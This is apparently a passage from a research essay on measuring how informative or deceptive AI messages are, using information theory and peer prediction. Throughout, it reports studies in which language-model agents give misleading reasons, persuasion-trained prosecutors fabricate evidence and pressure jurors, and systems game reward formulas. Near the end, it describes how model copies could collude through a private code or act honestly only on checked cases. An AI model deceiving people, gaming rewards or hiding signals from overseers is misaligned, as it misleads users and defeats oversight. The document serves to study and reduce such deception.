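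We would expect these results if listeners make too little allowance for selection. A system that has read much of the internet can find 20 true facts in favour of almost any policy, so finding 20 is little evidence that the policy is good. A listener who considered how the system chose the facts would focus on their strength and largely ignore their number. However, the experiments can't show that people made a mistake, because they measured opinions about what the government should do, which have no agreed right answer. Someone who hears a good argument for the first time may be right to change his mind.

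Correcting a selective sender is also harder than correcting a liar. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, some people heard a chatbot argue for a theory. Afterwards, the researchers told them that the chatbot might have used false information, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. Their confidence in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 below where it had started. If every claim had been true, the second chatbot would have had nothing to rebut and would have had to supply the facts that the first one left out. The warning alone might have made people distrust everything the first chatbot had told them, so we can't tell how much the rebuttals mattered.

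### Selection without instructions to persuade

Unlike the chatbots in those experiments, the AI agents in *Trilemma* had no instructions to persuade people. They assign staff to tasks in a simulated company on behalf of their users. Two of the users, Alice and Carol, have privately told colleagues that they won't work with Bob, who has repeatedly harassed them, but the team can fill every task only if one of them does. The agents have instructions not to reveal private information, but another agent keeps asking them for reasons.

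Of 140 agents based on models with downloadable weights, 135 tried to keep their user away from Bob, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons. The misleading reasons include what *Trilemma* calls misdirection, in which an agent says only true things but presents a substitute as its real reason. It might cite a real meeting that had nothing to do with its choice, for example. The 107 cases include both misdirection and false claims, so the total doesn't show how many agents misled their colleagues using only true statements.

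Whether misdirection counts as misinforming depends on what the message is supposed to be about. The agent's colleagues learn something true about the user's calendar but come to believe something false about her reasons. Many people would excuse that when the alternative is to expose someone who has been harassed. Some agents declined to explain themselves instead, but that usually left the task unfinished.

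### An experiment on selection alone

None of these experiments separates selection from everything else that makes a message persuasive. Costello and colleagues came close by asking their chatbot for accurate claims, but it still made a few false ones and could also change its tone, emphasis and the order of its points. The fact-checker also rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true, so we can't tell from the data how much people's beliefs would have differed if the theories had been true, which is what mutual information measures.

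In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) varied the sender's aim instead. They had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice. Sometimes the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as getting the person to think that paid mental health tools work better than free ones. Existing automated methods for spotting manipulation did not predict how far people's beliefs moved. But the researchers also instructed the chatbots with hidden aims to use manipulative tactics, did not restrict them to true claims, and did not tell any participants about the hidden aim beforehand.

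A better experiment would use only statements the researchers had checked in advance, vary the rule for choosing among them, and tell only some participants the rule. A simple version could use cars that are equally likely to be sound or defective. Each car goes through ten tests. Sound cars pass each test 80% of the time and defective ones 50%, and the participants know this. Every participant then reads that the car passed three tests and says how likely it is to be sound.

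If the inspector always reports the first three tests, the right answer is 80%. If she runs all ten and picks any three passes, it is 51%, because even most defective cars pass at least three. The participants would read the same three true sentences in both cases, so any difference between their answers would have to come from what they knew about the rule. Someone who knew that the inspector picked passes and still answered 65% would have made about half the necessary correction. Requiring senders to disclose how they select would be enough if people answered 80% when they didn't know the rule but made the full correction when they did, but it wouldn't protect people who answered 80% even when they knew the rule.

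The researchers could then give a chatbot a fixed list of true facts about a real question and repeat the experiment with different rules for choosing from the list. This would be closer to ordinary conversation, but there would no longer be an exact right answer to compare people's answers with. The surprising claim should be true for some of the questions, so that the researchers could tell whether people were learning to discount selective reports or just to distrust the chatbot.

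Feedback could be a further condition. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people with outside feedback deal with AI assistants that have been consistently helpful, consistently unhelpful or a mixture of the two. With selective senders, the effect of feedback would depend on what it was about. A buyer who checked each of the inspector's statements would find that the car had passed those three tests, and would probably trust her more next time. He would have reason to trust her less only if he learned that the car was defective or saw the results of the other seven tests.

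## Measuring the information and training AI systems on it

To measure how much a chatbot informs the people it talks to, a researcher needs the true answer to some question, many conversations in which the chatbot follows the same policy, and a measurement of what each listener believed about that question before and after the conversation.

### What a measurement needs

The fact has to vary between conversations. If every car in an experiment is sound, the condition of the cars has no entropy, and nobody can tell whether an inspector's reports depend on it.

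The number of conversations required depends on how finely the researcher records beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues asked people for a number from 0 to 100 before and after they talked to a model. Suppose 1,000 people's answers are spread over that scale and have nothing to do with whether a car is sound. If the researcher treats each of the 101 points as a separate belief, the answers will appear by chance to carry about 0.07 bits of information about the car. Sorting them into "high" and "low" reduces this error to less than 0.001 bits, but it treats 60% and 95% as the same belief.

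Without the first reading, the sender gets credit for what the listener already knew. For example, a buyer who has driven the car will have beliefs that depend on its condition even if the inspector tells him nothing.

Asking people is slow, and training a model takes thousands of conversations, so developers tend to use a second language model as the listener. Akbulut and colleagues point out that tests with simulated listeners are only as realistic as the simulation.

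### Which fact?

The result also depends on which fact the researcher chooses as the state. Suppose a buyer is choosing a car over the phone. An advert correctly lists the car's colour, which is one of eight equally common colours, but doesn't mention the brakes, which are worn in half of all cars. An inspector reports only on the brakes and is right 90% of the time.

| State | Information from the advert | Information from the inspector |
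|---|---|---|
| Colour | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Brakes | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Colour and brakes together | 3 bits | 0.53 bits |

If the state includes everything about the car, the advert is nearly six times as informative as the inspector. A system rewarded for the total information it conveys would learn to recite trivia, because a serial number of ten random digits carries 33 bits, as much as perfect verdicts on the brakes of 33 cars.

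The listener's question can determine which state to measure. If the buyer asks about the brakes, the state is the condition of the brakes, and the advert scores zero. But a buyer who knows little about cars may not think to ask about the brakes, and a good adviser would tell him anyway. A designer could instead count only the facts that would change the buyer's decision, but would then have to know what the buyer wants from a car.

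### Training a seller not to mislead

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, chose the facts and trained a model on what a simulated listener came to believe. In their main task, one language model plays a seller who wants a buyer, played by another model, to come to a house showing. The house has a garage and a basement, but it is not big, has no backyard and is not in a quiet neighbourhood. In the other tasks, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two agents bargain over some items.

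A separate language model reads the conversation and estimates what the listener believes about each fact. *Belief misalignment* is then

(1/n) × [Σ |φᵢ − bᵢ| after the conversation − Σ |φᵢ − bᵢ| before it],

where φᵢ is 1 if fact i is true and 0 if it is false, bᵢ is the probability the listener gives to it, and n is the number of messages the seller sent. A positive score means that the listener has moved away from the truth.

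To compare this measure with four others, Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate how deceptive 60 of the dialogues were.

| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Movement away from the truth | 0.79 |
| Deceptive regret | Size of the change in belief, in either direction | 0.74 |
| Deception count | Share of messages that a model judges deceptive | 0.67 |
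| Falsehood count | Share of messages that a model judges false | 0.61 |
| Deception rating | A model's rating of each message from 1 to 5 | 0.58 |

The two measures based on the listener's beliefs did best. With only 60 dialogues, the gap between them could easily be due to chance, so the ratings are weak evidence that people judged the direction of the change and not just its size.

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to play the seller, penalizing it for belief misalignment. On new dialogues, its misalignment score was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, 77.6% lower than the 0.49 scored by Meta's instruction-tuned version. Its task success was also about a quarter lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53, though they describe this as no significant sacrifice. Fine-tuning on a filtered set of dialogues reduced misalignment to 0.25 and left task success almost unchanged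 at 0.52. Telling a model to be truthful was unreliable. One model given that instruction had a misalignment score of 0.33 and another 0.75.

One weakness of the formula as a training target is that it weighs all five facts equally, so true statements can offset a lie. Suppose a buyer starts at 50% on every fact and gives 95% to anything the seller asserts. The seller truthfully mentions the garage and the basement, falsely says that the neighbourhood is quiet, and leaves out the rest. The buyer's total error falls from 2.5 to 2.05, so by this measure the seller has informed him, even if quiet matters more to him than the garage and the basement.

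The formula also divides by the number of messages, so a seller can halve the penalty by spreading the same deception over twice as many messages. And it scores each belief by its plain distance from the truth, which encourages the seller to exaggerate, as it did the rain forecaster. This does no harm when the seller knows all the facts, but it would matter for a model giving advice on uncertain questions. The logarithmic rule would avoid this problem.

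The trained model may have learned to report facts in general or only these particular facts. If every training dialogue was about the same house, a seller could do well by always saying that there is a garage and no backyard. Mutual information would then be zero for any seller, because the house never varies. Testing the model on houses with different features would show which it learned.

### Rewarding influence alone

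Path-specific objectives remove an agent's reward for changing a belief. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied the opposite case, an agent rewarded almost entirely for changing a belief. They used 1,221 criminal cases from 1674 to 1913 from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small language model played the prosecutor and had a fixed list of evidence to draw on. A larger one played a juror, who stated a probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was the juror's final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

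This reward does not depend on whether the defendant was guilty. Like the bribed inspector, the prosecutor gains from the same verdict every time. However, the list of evidence lets the researchers check one state, the contents of the record, so another model can pick out the claims the prosecutor invented.

Training made both prosecutors much more persuasive. The stubborn juror started at a 10% probability of guilt. Before training, the smaller model raised this by an average of 49 points and the larger by 37. After training, both raised it by an average of 86 points, to 96%. If half the defendants were innocent, a juror who reached 96% in every trial would be 1.35 bits less accurate on average than one who stayed at even odds.

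With the stubborn juror, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. By the end of training, the smaller model used false information in nearly every game with that juror and in 73% of games with one who started at 50%. The models also misrepresented real evidence more often and pressed the juror directly to change his mind. This behavior carried over to Abdulhai and colleagues' house and nutrition tasks, which Wei and colleagues had not used in training.

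Honest methods could work too. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games, allowing for differences between cases, models and prompts. Misrepresentation, false information and pressure were among the strategies most closely associated with large shifts in belief, but logical argument was also associated with such shifts. Rewarding a model for influence does not favour honest methods over dishonest ones.

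They tried four remedies:

- **Guidance.** Describing acceptable and unacceptable strategies in the prompt reduced the number of bad strategies per game by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger, before any training on the reward. The benefit faded during training. The models' reasoning showed that they knew which strategies the prompt prohibited, and they used them anyway.
- **Clean demonstrations.** Wei and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on 614 games free of bad strategies. With demonstrations from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, the initial reductions were 45% and 16%. These also shrank once training on the reward began.
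- **Penalties.** Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each kind of bad strategy cut their number by more than half, but the juror's belief shift then grew by only about a quarter over training. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations improved both results. Bad strategies fell by 72% and 61%, and the belief shift grew by 31% and 49%.
- **Training to detect fabrications.** The models became almost perfect at identifying invented claims, but they used about as many bad strategies as before.

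The penalties reduced pressure on the juror more than they reduced distortion of the evidence. One reason may be that the prosecutor is penalized only once per game for each kind of strategy, so it can invent more claims after the first without further penalty.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise their invented evidence as false. They collected invented claims from the start, middle and end of training, and asked the model from each stage whether each claim was true. Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false. But given the same claims, later models labelled more of them true, and all the models did worse when questioned in the role of prosecutor. On a sender-based view, some of the inventions would therefore count as mistakes, and the training itself would have turned some lies into mistakes, although the juror is equally misinformed in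 both cases.

### Paying for mutual information

A reward for mutual information would at least remove the prosecutor's incentive to argue the same way in every case. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) develops such a reward for questions whose answers nobody can check. Each person's reward depends on the mutual information between her reports and those of someone else who answered the same questions. This is a form of *peer prediction*, which rewards people for answers that help predict other people's answers.

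Their argument for honesty uses the data-processing inequality. Let X be what an inspector found, s(X) what she reports, and Y her colleague's report on the same car. She can decide what to say only on the basis of what she found, so her report is a processed version of X, and

I(s(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

Kong and Schoenebeck prove that a person can't raise her pay by lying at random, leaving things out or blurring a verdict, whatever her colleague does. Their proof assumes an unlimited number of similar questions, which each person receives in random order.

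The table applies the rule to two inspectors who are each right 90% of the time and make their errors independently. Half of all cars are sound, and half are red, whatever their condition.

| Policy of the first inspector | Her pay | Information about the car |
|---|---|---|
| Reports what she found | 0.32 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Replaces one report in five with a coin flip | 0.20 bits | 0.32 bits |
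| Always says "sound" | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Reverses every report | 0.32 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Agrees with her colleague that both will call red cars sound and the rest defective | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The fourth row shows the gap in the result. Swapping two labels loses no information, so the inequality becomes an equality and the reversed inspector gets full pay. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no payment scheme can close this gap in general unless it uses some prior knowledge of what people are likely to find. Reports that are 70% "sound" could come from honest inspectors in a town where most cars are good or from reversed inspectors in a town where most are bad. A scheme based only on the reports has to pay the same in both towns.

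They reply that reversing every answer is unnatural and risky, and takes as much effort as telling the truth. This is a good reply for strangers filling in a survey. It is less reassuring for AI systems trained together on the reward, because the reward doesn't favour plain English. Two copies of a model could come to signal a car's condition by whether a report ends with an exclamation mark. They would get the same reward as honest inspectors, but a human reader would learn nothing.

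The last row shows a different problem, since the inspectors' reports agree perfectly but are unrelated to the cars' condition. Kong and Schoenebeck exclude such cases by assuming that someone who makes no effort receives only a signal unrelated to anything other people see. Paint colour breaks this assumption, as does the popular test kit that responds only to the weather. A scheme that never checks reports against the truth can't distinguish agreement about the brakes from agreement about something easier to see.

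### Two repairs

The first fix is to reward the sender for how much the listener's accuracy improves. The reversed inspector then loses an average of 2 bits per car if her customers trust her, and a sender who uses a private code gets no reward when the listener can't read it.

Training a system this way requires somebody to know the truth for each example. The sender can also gain by inventing evidence for true conclusions. Suppose a car is sound, and a cautious buyer treats each favourable test as only 60% reliable. One real test raises his confidence that the car is sound from 50% to 60%. If the inspector also invents a second test, his confidence rises to 69%, and her reward increases by another 0.21 bits. An Old Bailey prosecutor paid for accuracy would have the same temptation whenever the defendant was guilty. The designer could include whether a second test took place as part of the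 state, so that a false belief about it reduced the reward, but would then need to keep track of every such claim.

The second repair counts only the information that the listener can use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes account of the observer's abilities. In the notation used here,

I_V(M→W) = H_V(W) − H_V(W|M),

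where V is the set of ways in which the listener is able to turn a message into probabilities. H_V(W|M) is the lowest average surprise at the true state that any method in V achieves with the message, and H_V(W) is the lowest without it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of encrypted text. Decrypting it adds no Shannon information, but it increases what a reader without the key can use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes a similar point about observers who can use only simple linear rules. A signal may determine the answer completely and still be of little use to them.

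An inspector's score depends on the choice of V. If V contains every possible method, usable information is the same as mutual information, and the reversed inspector gets the highest possible score. If V contains only this buyer's current way of reading reports and the option of ignoring them, and he starts with the right odds, usable information equals his accuracy gain, or zero if the gain would be negative. The reversed inspector then scores zero.

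The measure also fits teaching better than mutual information does. A mechanic who turns a 300-page test log into one clear paragraph can't add Shannon information, but she can make much more of it usable. Xu, Zhao and colleagues show that computation can create usable information, in violation of the data-processing inequality. They also show that researchers can estimate usable information reliably, even from complicated data.

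But Kong and Schoenebeck's case for honesty rests on that inequality, so a designer who adopts usable information loses the guarantee. The inspector is right more often in her garage than by the roadside, so her reports carry 0.61 bits if she says which test she used and 0.53 if she doesn't. For a reader who gives up on any report with a qualification in it, the reports that name the test carry 0 usable bits and those that leave it out carry 0.53. A reward based on that reader would teach her to sound equally sure of everything, which helps him but gives other readers less information.

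Somebody also has to choose V and keep it fixed. If the simulated listener keeps learning during training, it may learn the private code, and the code will then count as "usable" even though no person can read it.

### Peer prediction with language models

Researchers have tried these ideas on language models, where the reports are whole paragraphs and nobody can count how often each one occurs. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) instead uses a language model to estimate, word by word, how probable a reference answer is, both before and after the model reads the answer under evaluation. The score is the rise in the logarithm of that probability. The average score over many questions estimates the mutual information between the two answers.

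Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used such a score for training. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, which they call the expert, predicts one model's answer with and without seeing another's, and the second model earns

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer),

where the source is the model under evaluation and the target is the one whose answer the expert predicts. The expert never sees the correct answer and can be much weaker than the models it scores.

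In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, which restored most of the lost accuracy. The questions came from 85 subjects. The expert had only 135 million parameters, but this method worked better than training on the verdicts of a language model that judged the answers directly, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

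The expert's weakness seems to help. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror who can't work out a case alone and must rely on an informant. A good informant then greatly improves the juror's predictions and a deceptive one greatly worsens them, which makes the two easier to tell apart. When the models under evaluation were 5 to 20 times the size of a direct judge, the judge did worse than random guessing at identifying the deceptive ones. Peer prediction still worked when the models were over 100 times the size of the expert.

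A stronger expert could make the scores less accurate. The correlation between the scores and whether individual answers were correct was 0.19 with a 500-million-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. A direct judge of the larger size reached 0.24. A developer who has a capable judge and can trust it may therefore do better to use the judge instead of these scores.

The scores also depend on who else is answering. In one experiment with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half the group. This mostly did not happen with a much smaller expert. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models start from more similar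 assumptions in scientific subjects. Shared errors may also contribute, because a model with a popular misconception is good at predicting the answers of others that share it.

Two other projects tested how easily a system can cheat such scores. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, asked a language model how answers were related instead of how good they were. They replaced Shannon's measure, which is very hard to estimate in the worst case, with one based on the total difference between two sets of probabilities. Under deliberate attack, their score still separated good answers from bad ones with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance, while other methods could fall towards chance.

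Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, compared measures on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They altered the texts by removing content, for example by deleting every other sentence, and by embellishing them without adding content, for example with empty filler. Direct judgments by a language model agreed best with human ratings but were easy to inflate. Scores based on mutual information were much harder to inflate, and the most robust was a new one that compares texts statement by statement.

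One of their alterations reverses a review's verdict and keeps everything else. They require a good measure to score the altered review lower. Exact mutual information would fail this test if a reviewer reversed every verdict, because that only swaps the labels. A practical score can pass because the language model that calculates it interprets "accept" and "reject" in their ordinary senses. Qiu and colleagues' score has the same advantage because its expert is a fixed model trained on ordinary text. Their score is therefore closer to usable information than to Shannon's measure, with the expert's ability to interpret text as V.

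A few cases with known answers would also help. Qiu and colleagues suggest using them to choose the expert. They would also expose an inspector who reverses her reports. In a test of ten cars, an inspector who is right 90% of the time will get at least six right more than 99% of the time, and one who reverses her reports almost never will. Inspectors who go by the paint colour will be right about half the time, so catching them takes more cars. The checks have to be secret, or a system could use plain English for the cases it predicts someone will check and its private code for the rest.
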